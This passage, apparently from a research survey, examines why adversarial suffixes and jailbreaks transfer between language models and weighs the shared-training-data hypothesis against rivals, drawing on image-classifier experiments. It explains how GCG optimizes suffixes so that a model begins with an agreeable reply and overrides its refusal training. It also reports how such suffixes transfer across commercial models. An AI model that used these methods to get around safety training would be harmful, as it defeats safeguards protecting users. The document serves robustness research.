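# Non-robust predictive features in text data and the transfer of adversarial inputs between language models

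## Adversarial inputs, transfer and the idea that shared training data explains them

An adversarial input is one built or altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer or behave in a way its developers trained it to avoid. For image classifiers, it is usually a photograph with an added pattern too faint for people to notice. For language models, it is often a short string of words, word fragments and punctuation that looks like noise. A computer search finds such a string by testing candidates against one model, but the string sometimes also changes the behaviour of other models, including ones from other companies.

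*Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades* (2024) describes a search for suffixes that would make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, give essays higher scores. One of those suffixes also raised the scores given by larger Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's Gemini 1.5 models, although the search had used only the small Llama model.

One proposed explanation for transfer is that the models share training data. Language models from different developers learn from much the same web text, so they may pick up the same predictive patterns, including patterns that people do not recognise. An input that exploits such a pattern to mislead one model would then mislead another. Most of the direct evidence for this idea comes from work on images, and whether it carries over to text is an open question.

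### How language models learn, and what the search looks for

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system picks one, appends it and repeats. The model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers (its activations), which successive layers revise based on the tokens before it.

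Language models are trained in stages, as Angell, Brinkmann and He explain in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of unlabelled text, most of it from the web. Nobody specifies which patterns it should use, so it can learn any property of the preceding text that improves its predictions, whether or not a human reader would notice it. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example dialogues and comparisons between better and worse answers. This includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give a harmful answer despite this training.

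Different companies pre-train their models on much the same text, but the models learn to refuse later, from other data. Anyone who attributes the transfer of jailbreaks to shared web text therefore has to show how a pattern learned in pre-training can override that later training.

Most research on noise-like jailbreaks uses a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG leaves the user's request x unchanged and looks for a suffix s that makes a chosen opening of the reply, y, as probable as possible, which means minimising L(s) = −log p(y | x, s). The opening is a few words of agreement, because a reply that begins by agreeing tends to go on to comply. To choose which tokens to change, the search uses gradients, which measure how L responds to small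 changes in the input. To find a suffix that works widely, it adds up L over many requests and several models. The search keeps whatever lowers L, whether or not the suffix is readable or matches anything in the training data, so the existence of a working suffix is not evidence for any particular explanation of why it works.

An adversarial string is universal if it works on many different prompts, and it transfers if it works on a prompt or model it was not optimised for. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) separates transfer between prompts on one model from transfer between models. The distinction is useful because a string could work on every prompt given to one model because of a peculiarity of that model, so only success on a second model suggests that the two have something in common.

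Researchers had found adversarial inputs that transfer between language models before chatbots. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for triggers, short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output when placed in front of any input from a dataset. The triggers also worked, to varying degrees, on models that had other architectures or tokenized text differently. One trigger found using the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, also worked on the next size up. But the attacked models had learned from the same dataset, as Wallace and colleagues noted when they suggested looking for triggers that work across datasets. Shared data is most likely to explain transfer under these conditions, but the experiments cannot test that explanation because they never varied the data.

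### The shared-feature hypothesis

The explanation was first proposed for image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a classifier trained only for accuracy will use any signal that predicts the label, and that ordinary image datasets contain many signals that predict well but flip under changes too small for a person to see. They called these signals non-robust features. If the features belong to the data and not to one network, a second network trained on similar data will probably learn them too, and a perturbation that flips them for one network will transfer to the other.

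Zou and colleagues applied the idea to language models in the related-work section of their paper. They wrote that the theory "can also explain adversarial transferability, and perhaps also in some cases universality", because well-trained but non-robust models are likely to learn the same features despite differences in architecture and training. In their discussion of results, they noted that their suffixes had some effect even on Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose developers probably used quite different methods. They took this to suggest that some transfer should be expected among language models "trained on any similar sources". They did not report an experiment designed to test either suggestion.

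The blog post *The Case for Robustness* (2024) argues that because there are few internet-scale text datasets, it is plausible that many models share failure modes and use the same non-robust features, and that attacks like GCG will keep transferring. The post offers this as a guess, in a list of reasons for concern about AI alignment. More recently, *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's models share near-identical architectures, similar post-training recipes and, increasingly, training on the outputs of the same few leading models, as well as overlapping pre-training data. These similarities make shared weaknesses more likely, but also harder to attribute to the training text.

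Put as an argument, the hypothesis consists of four claims:

1. Web text contains non-robust features, that is, properties of a passage that predict well what comes next but that a change can undo while leaving the meaning intact for people.
2. Models that different teams train separately on such text learn the same non-robust features.
3. Adversarial strings work by activating those features.
4. Transfer therefore follows overlap in training data: the more text two models have in common, the more often a string found on one will work on the other.

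The claim about web text is less straightforward than the one about images. An image in a standard dataset has one label, and a perturbation can be too small to see. In text, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge, a reader can nearly always spot a replaced token. They still regard jailbreaks as the cleaner case, because the user's own words stay unchanged and, in principle, no added text should make a harmful request acceptable. A language model also predicts the next token rather than a single label, so a non-robust feature might be, to take a hypothetical example, a fragment of page-template code that reliably comes before a certain kind of writing.

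Even if web text contains many non-robust predictive features, two models trained on it need not learn the same ones, because the text may contain far more predictive patterns than any model uses. Shared training data makes overlap likely only if the networks also have similar tendencies in how they learn.

The presence of non-robust features in a language model does not show that adversarial strings exploit them. For images, Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that adversarial examples can have other causes, and they cite a construction by Preetum Nakkiran that exploits no non-robust features. Similarly, a language model could use many non-robust features while the strings found by GCG work through some other mechanism.

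If the first three claims hold, transfer should rise with data overlap, other things being equal. This relation is probably the easiest part of the hypothesis to measure, but finding it would not on its own establish the first three claims, because at least one rival explanation also implies it.

Transfer is also less consistent than a simple version of the hypothesis would predict. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), suffixes optimised on one small Qwen model succeeded about 25–36% of the time on a larger Qwen model, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of these models presumably learned from large amounts of web text. Either they share fewer features than the hypothesis requires, or later training stops most strings from exploiting the shared features.

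### Rival explanations and what they predict

An adversarial string may exploit an accident in one model's weights. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call such an input an adversarial bug in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, and propose a way to recognise one in image classifiers. They train four more copies of the network on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and check whether the altered image also changes the copies' outputs. If it changes only the attacked network's output, it exploits a flaw specific to that network.

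A pure adversarial bug should not transfer to any other model, even one trained on identical data. Reliable transfer therefore shows that bugs are not the only cause, though bugs would explain the many strings that fail on other models. Bugs and non-robust features can also mix. Crawford and colleagues think the two lie on a continuous spectrum, and a result from the GCG experiments is consistent with this. Zou and colleagues found that success on outside models rose during the first half of a search and then began to fall, while the suffix continued to fit the source models slightly better. The later steps seem to have fitted the suffix to peculiarities of the source models.

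Adversarial inputs may instead work because of gaps in safety training. Developers mostly teach models to refuse using the kinds of requests and tricks that people would write themselves, so a harmful request followed by a string of noise falls outside what the model learned to refuse, and the model may handle it poorly. If this were the whole cause, the choice of noise should matter little, and transfer should depend on how similar two models' safety training is, with no special role for web text.

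The first of these expectations looks wrong, because strangeness alone does not make an attack succeed. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with two weaker search methods, PEZ and GBDA, that also optimise 20 arbitrary tokens. When the methods were tested on one harmful request at a time against Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 56% of the requests and the other two succeeded on none.

Angell and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence against the same explanation. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions, and included the imitator's own refusals in the training data so that it would keep its safeguards. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then transferred better to the model it had imitated. The training data contained none of the other model's responses to harmful requests, so a shared gap in safety training is unlikely to explain the improvement.

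They propose that jailbreaks transfer because models come to represent inputs in similar ways, and jailbreaks exploit flaws in these shared representations. They compared 20 open models in pairs, measuring similarity by how often two models place the same harmless prompts close together. Pairs with very similar representations never showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The jailbreaks came from a benchmark of 33 strategies, and most were not noise, so the result bears only indirectly on unreadable strings.

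The corresponding idea for unreadable strings is that they carry some meaning. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, studied a small GPT-2 model and found signs that triggers approximate the meaning of the search's target text. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, used two models to search for garbled versions of short passages, and other models could answer many questions about the contents from the garbled versions. Their analysis suggests that models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the remaining words. Zou and colleagues also noticed readable fragments in some of their suffixes, including one that was roughly a request for the kind of reply the search was designed to produce.

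On this view, an adversarial string transfers for much the same reason as a plain English instruction. Transfer should then be stronger between models that represent meaningful content more similarly, and overlap in training data should matter only insofar as it makes those representations more alike. Removing the noise from a string and keeping the meaningful part should also preserve most of the effect, which the shared-feature hypothesis gives no reason to expect.

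Harder to tell apart from the shared-feature hypothesis is an explanation that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) put forward tentatively. A neural network can represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. The cost is interference. When the network reads off concept j, it gets

a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all i ≠ j,

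where a is how active a concept is and v is its direction. The sum is leakage from other concepts. On ordinary inputs few concepts are active at once and the leakage stays small, but an attacker can activate concepts in combinations that natural data never produces.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small synthetic networks where they could work out the best attack from the geometry. The attacks they found by search closely matched the ones they had worked out. Transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of concepts became more similar, and correlations in the training data shaped those arrangements. They found some of the same signs in image classifiers but did not test language models. If interference also causes adversarial vulnerability in language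 models, transfer will increase with overlap in training data, as the shared-feature hypothesis also predicts, but the adversarial string need not match any predictive pattern in the training text. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether whatever the string activates is predictive in that text.

Lastly, two models may be alike because one was trained on the other's outputs, which is called distillation. This complicates the best-known transfer result in the field. Zou and colleagues searched for adversarial suffixes largely on Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's responses, and the suffixes worked far better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2. They pointed this out and noted that in image research, attacks often transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones.

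Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have since measured the effect across groups of models. Their measure is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a given share of the group, divided by the group's size. They trained 20 varied classifiers of handwritten digits on labels produced by one teacher network. After this training, far fewer distinct attacks were needed to break 85% of the group, though each classifier was about as easy to break by itself as before. Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from a Claude Opus model also took fewer distinct attacks to break than their parent groups.

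If distillation is the main cause, transfer should be strong between a teacher and its students and among students of the same teacher, but weak between models that have only web text in common. This explanation overlaps with the shared-feature hypothesis, because a teacher's outputs are themselves training text and may pass on its non-robust features along with its skills. The two explanations differ in whether the shared features come from the web or from the teacher, and an experiment can distinguish them only if it is known which models were trained on another model's outputs.

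## Image experiments that established non-robust features

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which only adversarial perturbations reliably predicted the label, and the classifiers could then recognise ordinary photographs. This is the main evidence that adversarial perturbations can contain real predictive patterns. A second experiment in the same paper links those patterns to the transfer of adversarial inputs between models. Other researchers have since repeated, narrowed and disputed these results, and several of their objections are relevant to whether the idea applies to language models.

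### Usefulness and robust usefulness

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. How furry an image looks could be one, and so could a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to a person. They take the case of two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature's usefulness is its expected correlation with the label:

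ρ = E[y · f(x)]

Its robust usefulness is the same quantity after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to each input:

γ = E[min y · f(x + δ)], with the minimum taken over all δ in Δ(x)

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes. A feature is useful but non-robust if ρ is clearly above zero while γ is below zero, meaning the adversary can make the feature point to the wrong class on average.

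A hypothetical example shows why a classifier would learn brittle features. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 independent measurements, each with mean 0.04y and standard deviation 1, where the label y is +1 or −1. The sign of a single measurement matches the label with probability Φ(0.04), or about 51.6%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging all the measurements keeps the mean at 0.04y but cuts the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is now four standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right with probability Φ(4), or about 99.997%. If an adversary shifts every measurement by 0.08 against the label, no single measurement looks unusual, because the shift is less than a tenth of its standard deviation. But the mean of the average changes from 0.04y to −0.04y, and the classifier is wrong about 99.997% of the time.

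Suppose one more measurement is always +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. Its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and a shift of 0.08 lowers this only to 0.82. The average of the weak measurements, rescaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.97, but the attack lowers this to −0.97. Training for accuracy alone favours the average, even though the single measurement is safer to rely on. The usual countermeasure is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has perturbed.

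Whether a feature is robust depends on Δ(x), the set of allowed perturbations, which people choose. For images, this set is usually defined by a limit on the size of the perturbation. For text, it would have to be the set of edits that preserve meaning, which is much harder to specify.

### Training on perturbations alone

The main experiment had five steps:

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 95.3% of the test images correctly.
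2. They picked a new class for each training image and searched for a small perturbation that made the network assign the image to that class. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in an image, the largest perturbation they allowed would change each value by a little over two of its 256 levels.
3. They relabelled each perturbed image with its new class. To a person, the result looks like a dataset full of mistakes, with a photograph of a dog marked "frog".
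4. They trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled images only.
5. They tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

When the new classes were picked at random, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. On nine broad groups of animals from ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, the score was 87.9%.

In a stricter version, each class had a fixed replacement label, so every dog image was labelled "frog" and every frog image "horse". The visible content of an image predicted its assigned label perfectly, but a network that learned to call dogs frogs would get every dog in the test set wrong. The new network still scored 43.7% on the correct labels and only 16.2% on the shifted labels, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible objects.

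The stricter, fixed-replacement experiment addresses a problem with the random-label one. A perturbation towards "frog" may contain faint visible features of frogs, and a network could learn from these without using any non-robust feature. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this with a linear classifier that could use only ten features known to be robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy on clean test images when trained on the random-label data, but only 6.81%, which is below chance, when trained on the fixed-replacement data. Some of the 63.3% accuracy in the random-label experiment may therefore come from robust features, but Goh found no sign that any of the 43.7% in the fixed-replacement experiment does.

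As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, which should have few non-robust features to exploit. With fixed replacements, the new network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned to recognise the visible objects and give them the wrong names. Crawford and colleagues replicated the main result, scoring 62.0% and 33.4% on the two versions of the experiment.

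Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offered another explanation, that the second network may simply be copying the first, since every label in the new dataset matches an output of the first network. The experiment would then be an indirect form of distillation. Wallace showed that such copying needs no perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, then collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the correctly labelled test set.

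Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that their hypothesis describes this kind of copying. The experiment works when the second network has a different architecture, so the second network cannot be recovering the first one's weights. It learns features that the first network uses, and these would not help with new photographs unless they were predictive there. Some of those features are probably easy to see in Wallace's data. For example, a half-trained network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on a green background as a frog, and the second network then learns the same association. The reply seems right that the features are useful, but Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels is not, by itself, evidence that they are non-robust. The argument for non-robustness depends on the fixed-replacement version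 of the experiment, where relying on the visible features lowers the network's accuracy.

### Filtering a dataset, and predicting transfer

If non-robust features in the data make networks vulnerable, removing them should make an ordinarily trained network harder to fool. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and treated the activations in its last layer before the output as the robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced the same activations as the training image. Features that did not affect these activations came mostly from the unrelated image, so they no longer correlated with the label. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images using standard training. As a control, they also rebuilt the images from a standard network's features.

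| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean images | Under attacks of size 0.25 | Under attacks of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from robust features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from a standard network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

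Changing only the data gave the network a good deal of robustness, though much less than adversarial training did. Later work suggests that this gain is smaller than it looks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the images and tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack, a more reliable attack than the one in the original study. In one set-up, accuracy was 15.71% under the original attack and 3.65% under AutoAttack. They concluded that robust features in the data are not enough to make a model robust, and that part of the weakness comes from the model.

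Crawford and colleagues found a similar gap but explain it differently. Under an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, their network trained on rebuilt images scored 2.0%, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Most of the successful attacks seemed to change features that other networks trained on the same images also used, and few looked like bugs. Crawford and colleagues think that robust features are partly built out of small non-robust ones, so a network trained in the ordinary way learns the non-robust ones again. Under either explanation, this experiment is weaker evidence than the relabelling one, because the rebuilt images do not reliably produce robust networks.

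To test transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-replacement dataset, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. An architecture that classifies clean photographs well after this training must be good at learning the non-robust features that the ResNet-50 uses. They then measured how often adversarial images made for the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of each architecture. The architectures that had learned most from the perturbations were also fooled most often.

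This result is expected if shared features cause transfer, but it rests on five architectures, and one that closely resembles the ResNet-50 might do well on the first measure and badly on the second for some other reason. The experiment also used the same underlying photographs throughout, so it supports the claim that networks with the same training data share non-robust features, but doesn't show how quickly the sharing fades as their data diverge. Explaining transfer between language models also requires knowing how quickly it fades.

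### Adversarial images that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for adversarial images that fool one network and no other. The search favoured perturbations that fooled the target but that ten similar networks, trained from different random starting points, still classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, these perturbations fooled the target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary perturbations fooled the target 99.6% of the time and the new network 52.1% of the time.

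Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-replacement experiment. A network trained on images with ordinary perturbations scored 23.7% on correctly labelled photographs, while one trained on images with the non-transferable perturbations scored 2.5%. The second network scored 75.9% when tested against the shifted labels. It had learned to assign those labels to the visible objects and nothing useful from the perturbations.

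Some adversarial images are therefore bugs, at least when they are deliberately constructed this way. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that the result also strengthens the link between features and transfer, because the perturbations that did not transfer contained nothing useful to learn. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of the five architectures, it fell on the same trend line. The result also counts against Wallace's explanation, because the labels in Nakkiran's dataset match the first network's outputs just as well, yet the second network failed to copy the first.

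Another example by Nakkiran shows that a network can become vulnerable even when the data contain no plausible non-robust feature. The images are either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of them have the wrong label. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 were then enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

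Engstrom and colleagues accept all this and add that a dataset may contain useful non-robust features that only some architectures can learn. They claim that fixing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable, because the useful non-robust features would remain.

Crawford and colleagues found that bugs become less common as perturbations get larger. Their retraining test measured how far a perturbation shifted the outputs of the retrained copies, relative to the difference between natural images of the two classes. If a shift of less than a tenth of that difference counts as a bug, 64.3% of successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network were bugs when each colour value could change by 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Adversarially trained networks showed the same trend at larger sizes, from 42.8% at 5/255 to 3.5% at 32/255.

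Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a blind spot often takes a smaller change to the image than altering a predictive pattern. Once the allowed change is large enough, the search alters predictive patterns instead, probably because those patterns shaped the network during training and so dominate its gradients.

Two further results suggest that these are separate weaknesses. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images, the ordinary ones kept their wrong class 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the deliberately non-transferable ones returned to the right class. A training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% at 1/255, but didn't change the size of the perturbation needed to alter a data feature.

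The copies share an architecture and a training procedure as well as data, so the measure would also count any quirk they all get from the architecture as a data feature. The image results also give little guidance on which weakness adversarial suffixes tend to exploit, because suffixes have no size limit comparable to the one on image perturbations.

### Features that depend on the training objective

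All the networks so far learned from labels, but language models are pre-trained by self-supervision, in which the training signal comes from the data themselves. Li and colleagues examined whether non-robust features remain useful under self-supervised training. They used supervised networks to build one set of images containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones, and trained new networks on each set under four objectives. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal representation. The table gives the classifier's accuracy as a fraction of what the same objective achieves with natural images.

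| Training objective | Non-robust features, CIFAR-10 | Robust features, CIFAR-10 | Non-robust features, Tiny-ImageNet | Robust features, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the label (supervised) | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.880 |
| Match altered copies of the same image | 0.433 | 0.791 | 0.074 | 0.775 |
| Fill in hidden patches | 0.307 | 0.896 | 0.134 | 0.691 |
| Remove added noise | 0.512 | 0.831 | 0.141 | 0.861 |

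Robust features remained mostly useful under every objective, while non-robust features became much less useful when the network was trained without labels. Adversarial images transferred well between three different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks with the same architecture and different objectives. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

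The table's result for filling in hidden patches, the objective there most like predicting the next token, may not count against the shared-feature hypothesis in text, because the non-robust features in the table all came from supervised networks. When Li and colleagues extracted features from self-supervised networks, the features worked best, in nearly every case, under the objective they came from. In one version of the test, features from a network trained to fill in hidden patches gave 32.8% accuracy under that objective and between 9% and 22% under the other three.

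Self-supervised networks therefore have their own non-robust features. Li's results are compatible with language models sharing such features, since these models all start from much the same training objective. The results do suggest that adversarial inputs should transfer less well between a language model and a text classifier trained only on labels. They also mean that what Ilyas and colleagues found about features in supervised image classifiers cannot be assumed to hold for the features a language model learns.

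Part of the disagreement is about what makes a feature real. Li and colleagues call a feature real only if it is useful under many objectives. Ilyas and colleagues require only that it correlate with the label, and the 0.914 in the table supports them on that point. Nakkiran objects that every dataset trivially has non-robust features under their definition, because for any robust feature one can define a non-robust twin that agrees with it on all natural images and differs only on perturbed ones.

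Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their definition, which also covers features that combine a useful robust part with a useless non-robust part that an attacker can manipulate. They say their experiments exclude this case. In the fixed-replacement dataset, the useful part of such a feature would be paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would fail on clean photographs. Their network scored 43.7% on clean photographs. The case for non-robust features therefore depends more on that experiment than on the definition.

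The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), argues that a feature that predicts well but makes no sense to people could be a real pattern they cannot see, or a by-product of how deep networks process their input, much as lens flare comes from light interacting with the camera. Such a by-product can still be informative, as lens flare is about the position of the sun. It differs from a dataset artefact because it depends on the network's processing and not only on how the data were collected. If non-robust features are by-products of this kind, networks with similar designs could share them even when their training data overlap little, so transfer would be poor evidence of shared data.

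### Overlap with features that people recognise

Non-robust features may be less strange than adversarial perturbations make them look. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguish two things a non-robust feature might respond to. One is a dataset artefact unrelated to the visible object. The other is a small piece of something recognisable, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which predicts "dog" well but is easy to alter without anyone noticing. They call features of the second kind entangled with robust ones.

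To test whether robust and non-robust features are entangled, they trained a network on perturbations alone, as in the relabelling experiment, and tested it on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should do no better than chance. With random labels, it scored 21–23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 24–31% on nine ImageNet classes, where chance is about 11%. With fixed replacement labels, which penalise any use of visible features, it scored 11–14% on CIFAR-10 and 22–24% on the ImageNet classes.

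The stricter CIFAR-10 result is only just above chance, although Springer and colleagues treat it as a lower bound. The test also assumes that the rebuilt images contain only robust features, which is doubtful given the later findings on rebuilt datasets. The ImageNet results are clearer. At least some non-robust features seem to be fragments of patterns that people also use.

Entanglement would also explain why networks share fewer non-robust features than one might expect. A dog has many small parts that predict "dog", and two networks can reach the same accuracy by relying on different parts. In the same paper, a standard network correctly classified 58.3% of images rebuilt from another standard network's features, and 79.9% of images rebuilt from the features of a slightly robust network (one trained to withstand very small perturbations).

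Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found a similar pattern across architectures. They used targeted adversarial images, which count as successful only if they produce one particular wrong answer. These test for shared features better than untargeted images do, because two networks can both be wrong for unrelated reasons. Images made for a standard ResNet-50 succeeded 77.9% of the time on DenseNet-121, a network of the same broad type. They succeeded only 3.9% of the time on ViT, an image classifier built on the transformer architecture that most language models use, and 0.4% on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Images made for a slightly robust ResNet-50 succeeded more often on all three, including 33.4% of the time on ViT and 11.2% on CLIP.

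The second claim of the shared-feature hypothesis, that separately trained models learn the same non-robust features, is therefore only partly true of image classifiers. Networks of the same design share many of these features, but networks of very different designs may share few, even when their training images are similar. Language models are much more alike in design than a ResNet and a ViT, so design differences may limit sharing less among them. But their similar architectures could also account for some of the transfer that people attribute to common training text.

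Entanglement also makes the shared-feature hypothesis harder to distinguish from the idea that adversarial strings carry some meaning. If non-robust features in text are fragments of meaningful patterns, a string that looks like noise could work by activating several of them at once, and both explanations would be correct.

### Why a spurious feature need not be non-robust

Non-robust features and spurious features are different, though researchers sometimes treat them as the same, on the view that networks are vulnerable because they rely on accidental correlations. In a photograph of a dog on grass, the green background is spurious because grass does not make an animal a dog. But it may be fairly robust, since it fills much of the picture and a tiny perturbation might not hide it. The texture of the dog's nose is not spurious, because it is part of what makes the animal a dog, but it would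 be non-robust if a small perturbation could disguise it.

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi showed that making a network more robust can increase its reliance on spurious features. Their theory concerns linear models. For example, suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value, and the model can either put all its weight on the core feature, (1, 0), or split it equally, (½, ½). Both choices predict equally well. If an attacker can shift the inputs by a total Euclidean distance of ε, the prediction can change by at most ε times the length of the weight vector, which is ε in the first case and about 0.71ε in the second. Adversarial training therefore favours using the spurious feature, because the attacker must spread the same budget over more inputs.

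If the attacker can instead change every input by up to ε, the worst change in the prediction is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This equals ε whether or not the weight is split, so splitting it gains nothing. Splitting helps against this attack only if the spurious feature varies on a larger scale than the core one, because a smaller weight on it is then enough.

Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with ordinary ones on five benchmarks and found that the adversarially trained classifiers relied more on backgrounds. On ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects taken at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, these classifiers also lost more accuracy than expected from their scores on ordinary images. In another experiment, spurious correlations in the training data made networks more accurate under attack, as long as the same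 correlations held in the test data.

In text, a word that predicts a label for no good reason is a spurious feature, but it is also non-robust only if someone can remove or replace it without changing what the passage means.

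## Label-predicting words in text datasets

In many labelled text datasets, single words predict the label much better than they should, and a classifier trained on such a dataset learns to rely on them. Adding one of these words to an input can then change the classifier's answer. Researchers can therefore test the shared-feature hypothesis in text fairly directly by counting which words predict a label in the data, separately searching a trained model for triggers, and checking whether both methods find the same words.

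### What replaces the small perturbation

Ilyas and colleagues limit the size of image perturbations, but this limit has no equivalent in text because tokens are discrete, with nothing between "film" and "films". An attacker could slightly shift a token's embedding, the list of numbers a model first converts it into, but *The King is Naked* (2021) notes that most points in embedding space correspond to no word. The paper proposes judging text models by semantic robustness instead, meaning robustness to the kinds of change that people can cope with.

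Robust usefulness carries over to text if M(x), the set of texts to which people would give the same answer as x, replaces the set of small perturbations:

γ = E[min y · f(x′)], with the minimum taken over all x′ in M(x)

Suppose a feature is +1 when a sentence contains "nobody" and −1 otherwise, and most sentences with this word have the same label. The feature is useful because it helps predict the label. But rewriting "nobody is outside" as "there is no one outside" changes its value to −1 without changing the meaning, so the feature is non-robust.

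Researchers define M(x) in different ways. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) gives every word a list of similar words and allows any combination of swaps. In *InfoBERT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) require that a human judge would give an adversarial text the same label as the original, that the classifier does not, and that no word's embedding moves by more than a distance ε.

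Wang and colleagues also rank the words of a sentence by how strongly the model's error responds to a small shift in each word's embedding. They treat the most sensitive words as non-robust and the least sensitive, often punctuation and function words, as not useful. This ranking depends on how one trained model responds, so it does not show whether a word's sensitivity comes from a pattern in the data or an adversarial bug.

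In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) say that an attack on text might have to preserve the meaning, keep the grammar, change few characters and avoid looking suspicious. They asked people whether two published attacks, which swap words for supposed synonyms, preserved the meaning. On a scale where 4 means "agree", the average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70. In one film review, an attack replaced "riveting" with "baffling". When the researchers tightened one attack's rules to match human judgements of meaning and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

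Much of the apparent fragility of text classifiers therefore came from edits that changed the text's meaning. A claim that a textual feature is non-robust is only as reliable as the check that people would still give the original answer after the edit.

### Counting how well a word predicts

Most of the work on predictive words uses the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI). Each example pairs a premise sentence with a hypothesis sentence. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it might be true. The three labels are about equally common. Since the label depends on how the two sentences relate, a single word in the hypothesis should be a weak predictor of it.

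Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a word w and a label c,

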